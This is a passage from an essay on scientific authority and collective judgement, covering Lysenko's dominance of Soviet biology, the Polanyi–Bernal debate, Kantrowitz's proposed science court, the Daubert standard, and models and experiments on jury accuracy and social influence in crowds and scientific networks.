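Harvests might still have exposed the mistake, but the records were no longer reliable. Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetics to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but at the 1948 session he credited Lysenko's biology for it. Other breeders did the same, so their successes with genetics were counted as evidence for Lysenko's theory.

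Outsiders who counted the experts on each side faced a worse problem. Almost all of the 48 speakers who had not defended genetics or free discussion had praised Lysenko. Seven of the other eight recanted, leaving only Rapoport. This near-unanimity was worthless as evidence because everyone had the same reason to agree. In Japan, where biologists did not fully understand what had happened at the session, specialist journals discussed Lysenko's ideas seriously until the mid-1950s.

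Soviet genetics recovered slowly after Stalin died in 1953. Lysenko won over Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, with new promises of higher yields. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter asking the Party to end Lysenko's dominance. He lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser, and criticising Lysenko was still risky. Genetics returned to teaching and research after the Party removed Khrushchev in October 1964, but the official who had chaired the 1948 session ran the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978.

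### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the Hungarian-born chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that no authority could direct science well, however good its intentions. He illustrated this by asking how a team could finish a giant jigsaw puzzle fastest. If the helpers divide the pieces and work separately, few pieces will fit together. If each helper gets a complete set, the team will do little better than its best member. They should work on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that when someone places a piece, the others can see what next step it makes possible. If a supervisor directed every move, the team could act only on what that one person noticed.

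Scientists coordinate in the same way, by reading each other's published results and choosing their next problem accordingly. Nobody knows what the finished picture looks like, so the best person to take each step is whoever happens to see it. A central office can't know in advance who that will be, or what uses a discovery will have. In January 1945, neither Polanyi nor Bertrand Russell could think of a possible practical use for relativity when asked on a BBC panel show, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded.

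Scientists judge among themselves whether a piece fits. Polanyi wrote that scientific authority is "established between scientists, not above them". No scientist understands more than a tiny part of science, but most can also judge work in neighbouring fields. A physicist can assess some chemistry and a chemist some biology, and chains of such overlapping judgement connect fields as distant as astronomy and medicine.

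The Soviet case fits this part of his argument well. At the 1948 session, Vasilii Nemchinov said he found the chromosome theory easy to follow. As a statistician, he was a neighbour in Polanyi's sense, competent to judge the part of genetics that Lysenko understood least. Lysenko got a laugh out of the remark, and Nemchinov soon lost his job as head of a leading agricultural college. The physicists Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and Vitaly Ginzburg were among those who signed the 1955 letter. Physics institutes gave geneticists laboratories in 1956–57, years before they could work safely in biology.

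But overlapping judgement can spread mistakes. Each scientist accepts most of science at second hand, so if scientists in one field make a mistake and those in neighbouring fields don't look closely, everyone further along the chain will repeat it. Many scientists may then agree on something that only a few have checked.

### Bernal's case for planning

Polanyi's main opponent was the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal, a Marxist. In *The Social Function of Science*, Bernal (1938) argued that science had made it possible to end hunger and much disease, that these continued only because of outdated political and economic systems, and that society should consciously organise research to end them. He thought scientists already cooperated on the principle of "Not orders, but advice", and he wanted the rest of society to work the same way.

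Bernal expanded the essay into a book, *The Social Function of Science*, the next year. According to a review, he contrasted the haphazard science of western Europe with the planned and well-funded research of the Soviet Union. He also wanted to replace bulky journals with microfilm and a system that would send papers to the people who needed them. Polanyi could have welcomed this kind of central planning, since it would have helped each scientist see what the others were doing.

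Bernal's case is strongest on the choice of problems. Scientists who follow their own curiosity and the available money may neglect a disease that mostly kills poor people. Polanyi replied that science advances by unpredictable steps, and that "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." That goes too far, because a government can pay for research on malaria without knowing what the researchers will find. Polanyi also set aside the large amount of work done in industrial and government laboratories. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings seriously but thinks his main conclusions need to be more moderate.

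Polanyi's own evidence against planning was thin. In 1945 British officials asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects that deserved support. Polanyi sat on the chemistry committee and thought its list vague and trivial, and the universities ignored the results. But the Society could only make recommendations, so the episode is weak evidence about planners who control the money.

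Bernal damaged his own side more than Polanyi did. In 1949 he visited Lysenko with a delegation that had almost no training in biology, and they questioned him for six and a half hours. In a lecture afterwards, *Science in the USSR To-day*, Bernal said that Lysenko "gets results". He reported that Lysenko's methods had raised a millet yield from two to eighty per hectare, in units he thought were pounds. Eighty pounds is about 36 kilograms, a disastrous harvest for a hectare. Bernal had presumably got the units wrong, but he cited the figure as evidence of success.

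Lysenko assured Bernal that the state planned scientists' tasks but left their thoughts free. Bernal summed up the atmosphere as "You can do what you like, but you get hell if you do wrong", and thought it encouraged enterprise. But he could not find out what Soviet scientists thought by asking them. He named the physicist Sergei Vavilov, president of the Academy of Sciences and brother of Nikolai Vavilov, as someone who thrived in this atmosphere. In 1948 Sergei had publicly endorsed Lysenko, a compromise that let him limit dismissals at the Academy, and had written in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful".

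### Was it central direction or terror?

The Soviet state also directed physics, with much better results, so central direction alone is not enough to ruin a science. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, with help from its spies, and a hydrogen bomb in 1953, within a year of the United States. Landau, Tamm and Ginzburg all won Nobel Prizes.

Physicists also came under pressure from the Party. Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics* describes how officials accused Landau of "groveling before the West" and planned a 1949 conference of 600 physicists to reject relativity and quantum mechanics. Igor Kurchatov, who ran the bomb programme, took the matter to Lavrentiy Beria, the project's political chief. The bomb depended on both theories, and the conference was never held. The Party set the physicists' goals, funded their work and frightened them,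 but it never made a false theory compulsory.

The timing in biology supports the same conclusion. The state began killing geneticists in the mid-1930s, but their colleagues kept teaching and arguing until 1948, when the Party declared one answer correct and genetics collapsed. Terror did help enforce the ruling. The biologist Iurii Polianskii, whom Lysenko's supporters had driven out of his university post, later recalled fearing that he would break under torture and incriminate his friends. A government that only sacked people would probably have met more resistance. Central control of goals and budgets seems to have done much less harm than central control of conclusions, at least in these two sciences.

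Physics also had the advantage of a clear test, since Stalin could learn the same day whether a bomb had exploded. Soviet wheat usually yielded 700 or 800 kilograms per hectare but could reach 2,000 in exceptionally good conditions, so the weather could easily hide the fact that a farming method was useless. The people reporting the yields also had good reason to exaggerate them.

Polanyi's argument from dispersed knowledge therefore explains only part of what happened. The government knew from experts in 1929 that vernalization should be tested first, but it failed to act on this advice and later made it dangerous for anyone to repeat the warning. Kojevnikov (1999) writes that every society has to decide which questions belong to scientists and which to politicians. In 1948 Soviet politicians claimed the authority to decide how heredity works.

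### Polanyi's defence of orthodoxy

An article in The Spectator (1949) complained that Soviet scientists now had "a scientific party line to toe". Western scientists had an orthodoxy too, and Polanyi defended it. He argued that journals have to reject most implausible work or cranks would swamp them. He noted with approval that laboratories would strongly discourage anyone from retesting Lysenko's central idea, that acquired traits can be inherited. In 1947 the distinguished physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving off impossibly large amounts of energy when they struck a metal wire. Other physicists ignored the experiments even though they couldn't find the flaw, and Polanyi thought they had missed nothing by doing so.

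Polanyi defended this system even though it had rejected his own best-known theory in chemistry. As a young man he had proposed an explanation of adsorption, the way gases stick to solid surfaces, that contradicted the accepted theory of the American chemist Irving Langmuir. He defended it in Germany before leading scientists, including Albert Einstein, but failed to persuade them, and chemists accepted it only much later. Jones's *Orthodoxy and Dissent* reprints a passage from Polanyi's 1963 article about the affair, in which he wrote that science must allow only limited dissent, and that the authority of current opinion is indispensable although its dangers are "an unceasing menace to scientific progress", and asked only that scientists admit this.

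The two orthodoxies treated dissenters very differently. Scientists rejected Polanyi's theory about gases, but he still became professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, while Soviet geneticists lost their laboratories. In Polanyi's system, successful dissenters also gain great prestige. Physicists took eleven years to accept Max Planck's quantum theory, and within another thirty they were ranking him almost with Newton. But Planck's theory and Polanyi's are known today because they were eventually accepted. Nobody can count the sound ideas that were rejected and never reconsidered, so these examples can't show how often scientific orthodoxy is right to reject dissenters.

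## A court for scientific facts: the American proposal of 1967 to 1977

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, argued for nearly thirty years that the United States needed an official body to settle scientific disputes. He opposed rulings like the Soviet one on heredity, and *The Separation of Facts and Values* (Kantrowitz, 1995) cites Lysenko's genetics as an example of a claim given the credibility of science because it suited someone in power. He thought policymakers should not also state the facts, so he proposed a separate institution to do that, with no say over policy.

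Kantrowitz first set out the idea in the journal *Science* in 1967. Governments were making more and more of what he called mixed decisions, which are partly scientific and partly moral or political, and they often had to act before scientists agreed. One such decision was whether to build supersonic airliners that might damage the ozone layer. Officials usually asked an advisory committee. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), Kantrowitz objected that committee members often arrived with their minds made up and were not accountable to the public.

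By the 1970s scientists were also arguing in the newspapers. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) recalls New York Times advertisements in which hundreds of scientists opposed nuclear power one day and hundreds supported it on another. Mazur, a sociologist who had independently thought of a similar court, found that opposing experts didn't address each other's arguments and had often never spoken to each other.

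### How the court would have worked

In 1976 a task force set up by President Gerald Ford's administration turned the idea into a procedure. Kantrowitz chaired the task force, and Mazur was a member. A government body facing a decision would pay for a hearing. Physics Today reported in May that possible subjects included nuclear reactor safety and pesticide use. Interested groups would apply to argue each side, and the court would choose among them much as agencies choose contractors.

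The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields. In a dispute about radiation and cancer, for example, they might include a chemist and a statistician but no radiation biologist. Kantrowitz hoped such people would be able to follow the arguments but would not have already taken a side. Polanyi had relied on the same overlap between fields to keep scientists honest, though he did not want to make anyone a judge.

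Each side would first list its factual claims, and the other side would accept or challenge them. Accepted claims would go straight into the final report. The advocates would then cross-examine each other in public about the challenged claims, and the judges would say which ones they thought were correct and which nobody could yet settle.

The report would only advise politicians. Mazur wrote in his own early proposal that the judges might be able to say how many cancers a given amount of radiation would cause, but had no special wisdom about how many a country should accept in return for electricity.

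### Wide support, but no trial

Kantrowitz called his invention the Institution for Scientific Judgment. A journalist called it the "science court", and Mazur thinks the name did lasting damage because it reminded people of Galileo's trial. Even so, about 250 people attended a meeting on the plan in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, its most famous critic when she arrived, ended up endorsing a trial run. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed one too. Both presidential candidates had supported the idea in principle, but Jimmy Carter's new administration had other priorities and dropped it.

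The best chance of a real case came in Minnesota, where two electricity companies wanted to build a 172-mile high-voltage line diagonally across farmers' fields. Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, a 1978 news report that also covers the science court, reports that Governor Rudy Perpich's staff identified three issues: how much the companies paid for the land, whether they had followed the law in choosing the route, and whether the line endangered health. The staff left the first two to the legislature and the courts, and in March 1977 Perpich proposed a science court for the third. Officials at the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to pay for it.

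The companies agreed that the court should consider only health and safety. The farmers also wanted it to ask whether anyone needed the line, whether it could go elsewhere, and what right the companies had to take land, and they wanted the governor to be the judge. Perpich refused both requests in spring 1978, and the court never met. The farmers' side had not rejected the idea outright. The protesters' newsletter carried articles in favour of a science court in December 1977, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy*.

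The physicist Barry Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone interviewed protesters and concluded that health had never been their main concern. The farmers objected to giving up land without their consent for a line they doubted was needed. Casper was not neutral, since he ran for lieutenant governor on the issue and won 20% of the primary vote with his running mate. But his explanation fits what the farmers asked for. Even a fair finding that the line was safe would have helped the companies by making safety look like the only question. Kantrowitz replied that a court could also examine the factual side of the farmers' other complaints, if it stayed out of arguments about values and ways of life.

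In spring 1977 federal energy officials held a hearing of roughly the kind Kantrowitz wanted, using advocates, critics and a panel of evaluators to compare eleven designs for fusion reactors. James Decker, who chaired the committee that organised it, was generally pleased. Some critics did not take the job seriously, but others changed their minds about a design when its advocates produced convincing evidence. Kantrowitz said the hearing worked because the department could order people to take part, a power the governor of Minnesota lacked, but it probably also helped that none of the participants stood to lose land.

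Mazur noticed a similar obstacle in later small trials at universities. The side losing the political fight always wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be pushed into one. A voluntary science court would therefore have struggled to get both sides to attend.

### Can anyone separate facts from values?

Casper argued in 1976 that the court could not even choose its questions without making political judgments, and events in Minnesota soon provided a good example. In *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, Cranor (1993) found a deeper difficulty that remains even after everyone agrees on the question.

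Suppose that 10 of 50 rats fed a chemical develop tumours, against 4 of 50 rats not fed it. If the chemical were harmless, chance alone would put 10 or more of those 14 cases in the fed group about 7% of the time. To limit false discoveries, scientists conventionally call a result statistically significant only if this figure is 5% or lower, so they would report no significant effect. A health agency that worries more about missing a poison might set the limit at 10% and call the same result positive, and neither would be wrong about the rats.

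A science court could avoid choosing a limit by publishing only the tumour counts and the 7%. Cranor answers that a report without any such judgments would mean little to anyone except specialists. Politicians want to know what small doses do to people, and estimating that from large doses in rats requires assumptions that the data do not settle. Experts who disagree about policy will often disagree about these assumptions too.

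Kantrowitz accepted that the decision to separate facts from values is itself a value judgment, but argued that "you can better separate facts and values if you try." When a 1993 government report by Vice President Al Gore dismissed the science court because the separation was doubtful, Kantrowitz answered that Gore did not want to separate them. Kantrowitz was not very good at separating them himself, since the same essay treats alarm about global warming largely as a symptom of modern pessimism and of scientists' desire for funding.

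Mazur had better evidence. At Syracuse University he asked two scientists who thought high-voltage lines were dangerous to list their factual claims, then sent the list to scientists who thought the lines were safe, who complained that the claims were vague and untestable. The first two scientists rewrote the claims, and their opponents found the new version much clearer. Mazur stopped there, satisfied that he could isolate the factual questions. In all his trials, the two sides disagreed about fewer facts than they had expected.

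He called the objection about values a red herring. One can ask whether chemicals leaking at Love Canal, a polluted neighbourhood in New York State, made residents ill without asking what the government should do for them. This argument answers Casper better than it answers Cranor, whose problem arises in deciding how much evidence of illness is enough. The court could still have helped by stating its assumptions and showing how its answer would change under different ones.

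### Who chooses the judges?

The task force wanted scientific agencies to choose the judges together. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin doubted that they could find judges without prior leanings. Richard Talbott, writing in a law journal, thought that anyone competent to understand a dispute would already have a firm opinion about it. Choosing judges from neighbouring fields partly answers Talbott's objection. But a politician who trusts the judges because the agencies picked them has to trust the agencies, and would need another expert to say whether they chose well, which leads to a regress in which each expert's authority depends on another's.

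In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a novice listening to two experts who disagree, as the politicians Kantrowitz wanted to help had to do. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use to decide which one to trust.

A novice can judge experts partly by how they argue with each other. She cannot check most of their claims, but she can notice that one expert keeps answering objections while the other ignores them. Cross-examination is a good way to bring this out, but it also rewards people who are quick and confident, and a slow speaker may know more. The legal scholar Abraham Sofaer made a related complaint about the science court, saying that adversarial procedures are better at giving each side a fair hearing than at finding the truth.

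She can also ask how many other experts agree with each side, or how experts rate each other's competence, including through the degrees and posts they award. Both kinds of evidence lead back to the regress. A doctorate, for example, is a good sign only if the people who granted it knew the subject, and the novice can't judge them any better than she can judge the experts she started with.

Outsiders can more easily understand evidence about experts' interests and biases. If a power company pays an expert, that is a reason to discount his opinion that its power lines are safe. But a paid expert can be right, and in a bitter dispute both sides may have something to gain.

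Goldman thought past track records might be a novice's best evidence, because she can sometimes check them without any expertise. A novice who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. If he keeps being right, she has a reason to trust him that does not depend on another expert's word, and the regress stops. A science court would have found it hard to build such a record, because nobody can directly observe whether a power line caused three extra cancers in a county over twenty years.

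Goldman's discussion of numbers also applies to the nuclear petitions. If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement gives the novice no further evidence. A follower who would have caught some of the guru's mistakes does add evidence, even if he learned the subject from the guru. Three hundred signatures could therefore be strong evidence if the signers had studied reactors themselves, but almost no evidence if they had signed because they admired the first person on the list.

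### When the evidence changes

Some critics feared that the court's findings would become dogma. The biologist Barry Commoner called the plan "a very serious attempt to reintroduce authoritarianism in science." Nelkin expected readers to forget the judges' caveats and remember only which side had won. Others thought a ruling could cut off funds for researchers on the losing side, who might be the most likely to find any mistake in it.

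Defenders replied that a finding would hold only until new evidence appeared, a condition described in Martin's *Proposed Science Court* (1977). Kantrowitz agreed that politicians who have acted on a finding have an interest in preserving it. He wanted them to treat it as interim, and thought the most important facts to publish were about what scientists did not yet know.

This is the right principle, but the task force's plan did little to enforce it. A government body had to sponsor each hearing, and a body that had acted on the first verdict would have had the least reason to pay for a second. A fixed date for reopening each case would have been a better safeguard.

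Mazur eventually decided to do without the judges. In his trials, the claims that remained in dispute were always ones that nobody had the data to settle, so he expected judges to report only that the answer was unknown. He would have kept a referee to help the two sides list the facts they agreed on and the facts they disputed. This would avoid having to choose judges, and no verdict could remain in place after the evidence had changed. But his conclusion rests on a handful of small trials, and sometimes one side is plainly wrong. If Lysenko had faced a geneticist under these rules, the referee would have listed the existence of genes as a fact in dispute.

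### Daubert: every judge a gatekeeper

In ordinary American courts, judges applying the older Frye standard decided whether to admit expert evidence by asking whether scientists in the field generally accepted the method behind it. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess the method's reliability themselves. Besides general acceptance, they can consider whether the method has been peer reviewed and published, how often it gives wrong answers, and what standards control its use.

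Kantrowitz wanted scientists to judge scientific claims for the whole country. Under Daubert, a judge trained in law decides which experts a particular court may hear, and the jury or judge still has to decide whether to believe them. A mistaken ruling usually does less damage than a mistaken national verdict would, because another court can reconsider the question. But appeal courts now give trial judges a lot of leeway on these decisions, so two judges can treat similar evidence differently.

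It also leaves the decision to a novice. Wagner (2005) objected that Daubert lets opposing parties fight over the quality of studies and so bypasses the scientific community's collective judgment. Faigman, in *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*, notes that most lawyers learned early that they were unsuited to medicine or engineering, and proposes bringing peer review into the courts. Jurs proposes that Congress create a specialised federal court for the hardest scientific cases, but the problem of choosing its judges would return.

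Judges can consult an official reference manual on scientific evidence, but the manual too became a political issue in early 2026. A group of attorneys general argued that its chapter on climate science did not belong there, and the Federal Judicial Center removed the chapter. Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* quotes the response of Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, that judges and scientists had overseen the chapter and a separate group had reviewed it anonymously. The Academy has since announced a review of how the chapter was developed, according to Law360's *Nat'l Science Org To Review Judiciary's Nixed Climate Chapter*.

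### Citizens as the jury

Since 2020, the political scientist Zeynep Pamuk has made the most developed case for reviving the science court. Her *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?* starts with a decision from 1976, the year of the Leesburg meeting. After swine flu killed an American soldier that year, the director of the Center for Disease Control telephoned his advisers to make sure they would not oppose vaccinating everyone within three months. President Ford quickly accepted the plan, and 40 million people got the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and researchers linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. A later report found that the advisory committee had suppressed dissent for the sake of consensus.

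Pamuk would keep Kantrowitz's rival experts and cross-examination but replace the scientist-judges with randomly chosen citizens, who would advise on a policy question, such as whether to close schools in an epidemic. In Undark's interview *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she called the original court elitist and said that one cannot debate the science apart from its use. She granted that open disagreement might make people trust scientists less. But she pointed out that it also shows the public the limits of that disagreement, since it would not hear the scientists claim that vaccines are useless.

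Choosing jurors at random is a good way to avoid having anyone pick the judges, but it doesn't help the jurors decide which expert is right. Someone still has to pick the advocates, and two advocates on a stage can make a field look evenly split when almost everyone in it agrees. If the jury votes to keep schools open, nobody will know whether it doubted the forecasts of infection or cared more about children's education, two reasons that Kantrowitz wanted to keep separate.

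Citizens' juries are already popular in Britain. Gavi's *Could ‘Science Courts’ help build public trust?* describes one from 2022 on editing the genes of human embryos. The jurors heard experts and deliberated for four days, then wrote a detailed report on the conditions they would want. This is encouraging evidence that laypeople can follow technical testimony, but the jurors were mainly deciding what to allow and did not have to settle a dispute between scientists.

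In *Who Wants Stricter Rules?*, Constantin suggests something narrower and closer to questions of fact. Public hearings, with arguments on both sides, would consider whether a researcher had committed fraud. A professional association would publish the procedure, and anyone who followed it could set up a "science court". No central office would choose the judges, but if two courts disagreed, the public would have to work out which one to believe.

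## Experiments and models of groups that follow one authority

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet calculated how much more accurate a court with several judges can be than a court with one. His result, now known as the jury theorem, applies when a group votes on a question with two possible answers, every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right more often than any single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

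Suppose five judges are each independently right 70% of the time. All five are right in 17% of cases, exactly four in 36% and exactly three in 31%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. A majority of 11 such judges is right about 92% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98%.

Voting makes things worse if the judges are usually wrong. If each of the five is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and a larger group does worse still. Intelligent people can be usually wrong on a question with a tempting wrong answer. In the experiments in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, people received some information about each other's answers and could change their own. The group's final accuracy depended heavily on how likely people were to answer confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from people who had admitted they were undecided.

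### Five votes that count as one

The theorem also depends on the judges making their mistakes independently. Suppose one of the five judges is a revered authority, though no more accurate than the others, and a colleague starts copying her vote. The majority is then right 78% of the time, the same as with three independent judges. If a second colleague copies her too, the three always form a majority, so the court is right 70% of the time, the same as if she judged alone. Like the followers of Goldman's guru, the two copiers add no evidence, although the public still sees five votes.

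Correlated error can also arise without any copying, for example from a shared textbook. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, r, which is 0 if the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Suppose that n judges each estimate a number, their errors are typically the same size, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is r. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

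n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges.

The formula comes from the variance of the errors, which is the average squared error if the judges have no overall tendency to guess too high or too low. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n. If the errors are correlated, averaging cannot remove the part they share, and the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of a single judge's errors.

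With 100 judges and a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 100/30.7, or about three independent judges. A thousand judges would also count as about three, because the total can never exceed 1/r. If the correlation were 0.05, a hundred judges would count as about 17. A committee may therefore gain more accuracy from a few members who trained elsewhere than from hundreds who trained together.

The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for votes. In the court with two copiers, three of the ten pairs of judges always vote alike, so the average correlation is 0.3. The formula therefore gives 2.3 independent judges, although the court does no better than a single judge.

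### Seeing other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how a group's accuracy changes when its members learn each other's estimates. They divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each group six questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times, earning money for estimates close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's estimates on another two, and nothing on the remaining two.

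Seeing each other's estimates made the students agree much more, but did not make the groups significantly more accurate. The true answer tended to end up near the edge of the range of estimates, and the students grew more confident without good reason. Lorenz and colleagues warned that if a government asks several specialists for advice and their predictions cluster around a wrong number, it will trust that number more because the specialists agree.

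The result surprised other researchers. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites an earlier experiment in which people became more accurate after seeing statistics or arguments from the rest of their group.

A group can lose diversity without becoming less accurate. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. For example, if the true number is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140, their average is 110, which has a squared error of 100. Their individual squared errors average 1,000, and the variance of their guesses is 900. If they compare notes and change their guesses to 100 and 120, the average is still 110, so the group is as accurate as before, even though the variance has dropped to 100. Both people are also closer to the truth. Something similar happened in Zurich. Another researcher's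 later analysis found that the students' individual errors had shrunk.

The Zurich experiment also did not test authority, because all 12 students had the same access to the others' estimates and nobody could claim to be an expert on Swiss crime. *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) compared groups of equals with groups in which one person had far more influence. Becker's 2018 dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, describes the experiment in detail.

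The researchers recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate things from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They put 1,040 of them into 26 networks of 40. In half of the networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in the other half one randomly chosen person had many more than anyone else. Each person in a network made an estimate alone, then revised it twice after seeing the average estimate of the people they were connected to. The other 320 participants also made three estimates, but didn't see anyone else's.

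| | Change in error of the group's mean | Change in error of the group's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal connections | −10% | −12% |
| One central person, whose first estimate pulled towards the truth | −43% | −48% |
| One central person, whose first estimate pulled away from the truth | +19% | +32% |
| No contact | No significant change | No significant change |

In the equal networks, the estimates became 43% less spread out, much as in Zurich, but individual errors fell by 23%, compared with 3% among people who had no contact. The groups improved because people who started closer to the truth changed their estimates less, which drew the others' estimates towards theirs. Accurate people were usually closer to their neighbours' average and so had less reason to move, but they still changed less after Becker adjusted for this. The groups therefore gave more weight to their better-informed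 members without anyone having to identify them.

In the centralised networks, the group moved towards the central person's initial estimate. The correlation between the group's movement and the initial gap between the central person and the group was 0.92. Even a badly wrong central estimate could help if it lay on the same side of the group's average as the truth. If the truth is 100 and the group's average is 90, a central estimate of 120 pulls the group towards the truth, while an estimate of 70 pulls it further away. Over all the questions, the good and bad effects roughly cancelled out, and Becker found no reliable change in accuracy. The abstract of *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* makes the stronger claim that centralised groups are more likely to increase in error.

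Becker also ran simulations based on data from Zurich and concluded that the earlier experiment was too small to detect the improvement found in the equal networks. So social influence does not generally ruin a crowd's judgement. When influence is concentrated in one person, the crowd's accuracy depends on that person. The researchers picked that person at random, so their results can't show how a group would do with a real expert at its centre.

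### When one person beats the average

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, called centralisation the key network property for the accuracy of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argued that the effect of centralisation depends on people's initial guesses. When people estimate a quantity they know little about, most guess too low and a few guess far too high. The Zurich students' first guesses for the number of murders had a mean of 838 and a median of 170, while the true number was 198.

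Suppose nine people guess 150 and a tenth guesses 10,000. Their average is 1,135, which is too high to be useful. If they had followed one member chosen at random, they would have answered 150 nine times out of ten. Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that concentrated influence tended to help when the first guesses included a few extremely high ones, and that equal influence tended to do better otherwise.

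This is a weak argument for having an authority, because the central person helps without knowing anything special. The group could get the same 150 by taking the median, without the risk of ending up with 10,000.

A better reason to follow one person is that she knows more. If the errors in a crowd have an average correlation of 0.3, the crowd's average is never more accurate than the average of about 3.3 independent members, and its typical error can't fall below about 55% of one member's. An expert whose typical error is half that of an ordinary member will therefore beat the average of a million such people. If the members' errors were independent, the average of five would beat her.

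Even then, the group should not ignore everyone else. If the expert's errors are unrelated to the crowd's, the best weighted average of their estimates has a typical error about 37% as large as an ordinary member's, compared with 50% for the expert alone. But if the crowd learned all it knows from her, adding its opinion gains nothing. These results also assume that the group can tell who the expert is and how good she is, which novices find hard.

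A central person can also waste good information. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, had groups of 18 people guess whether a computer had picked white or blue. Each person got a private clue that was right 70% of the time. They then guessed repeatedly, each time after seeing the previous guesses of the people they were connected to. More than half of the 18 clues will be right about 94% of the time, so anyone who can see all the first guesses should do very well.

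In three of the networks, one person could see everyone's guesses while most of the others could see only a few. These groups did surprisingly badly, even when a large majority of the clues were right. Central people tended to stick with their own clue when it disagreed with the majority, and the others were too reluctant to copy the central person. Everyone had a map of the network and could decide whom to trust, whereas people in Becker's centralised networks saw only an average and so followed the central person without knowing it.

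The researchers then repeated the experiment with one of these networks, this time without giving the central person a clue, and told everyone about the change. This removed more than 70% of the mistakes that central people had made when their clue put them in the minority, and the others copied the central person more often. The result is encouraging for a public body whose job is to collect and report researchers' findings, if everyone knows that it has no position of its own to defend, but less so for a committee of eminent researchers who have already published their opinions on the question.

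Groups in which everyone could see everyone did best overall. But the participants received all their evidence at the start, whereas scientists have to collect theirs and choose experiments partly based on what they already believe.

### Four doctors and a new treatment

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, a 2007 paper by the philosopher Zollman, imagines four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that is better. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they favour, so only the last two test the new one. Both get slightly discouraging results, each of which would occur 40% of the time if the new treatment were better and 60% of the time if it were worse.

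If all four share their results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. They all now prefer the old treatment and stop testing the new one, so they never discover the mistake. The chance of two such misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, her estimate would still have been about 56%, and she would have run another trial.

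Zollman then simulated larger groups. Each scientist starts with a random opinion, tries whichever treatment seems better, and updates that opinion by the rules of probability, using their own results and those of the scientists they are connected to. The simulation ends when everyone has gone back to the old treatment or everyone is almost certain that the new one is better. Zollman compared three arrangements. In the first, the scientists sit in a circle and hear only from the two next to them. In the second, one scientist in the circle is also connected to everyone else. In the third, everyone hears from everyone.

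The circle found the better treatment most often, and the group in which everyone heard from everyone found it least often. When everyone hears the same unlucky results at once, they can all give up on the better treatment. In the circle, those results reach only a few people, and others keep testing it. But good results also spread slowly, so the circle took much longer to reach the right answer.

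The group with one central scientist came between the other two in both speed and reliability. This is not good evidence against central authorities, because connecting everyone to everyone, which removes the central scientist's special position, made the group even less reliable. Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six people. Among the six-person networks, those with more connections failed more often, but how unequally the connections were distributed made no difference. The model therefore points to the danger of a whole community changing its mind too fast. Its central scientist only passes on results and cannot tell anyone which treatment to use.

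Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, showed that strong initial opinions, like poor communication, can protect a group from abandoning a treatment too soon, because stubborn scientists keep testing it after a few bad results. But if the scientists are both stubborn and isolated, they may never agree. Disagreement needs to last long enough for the community to test the alternatives, but not indefinitely.

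*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) describes a similar model in which scientists prefer, other things being equal, to do what their neighbours do. This preference generally made it harder for the community to reach an accurate consensus, and sometimes the community split permanently into camps.

### The stomach ulcer story

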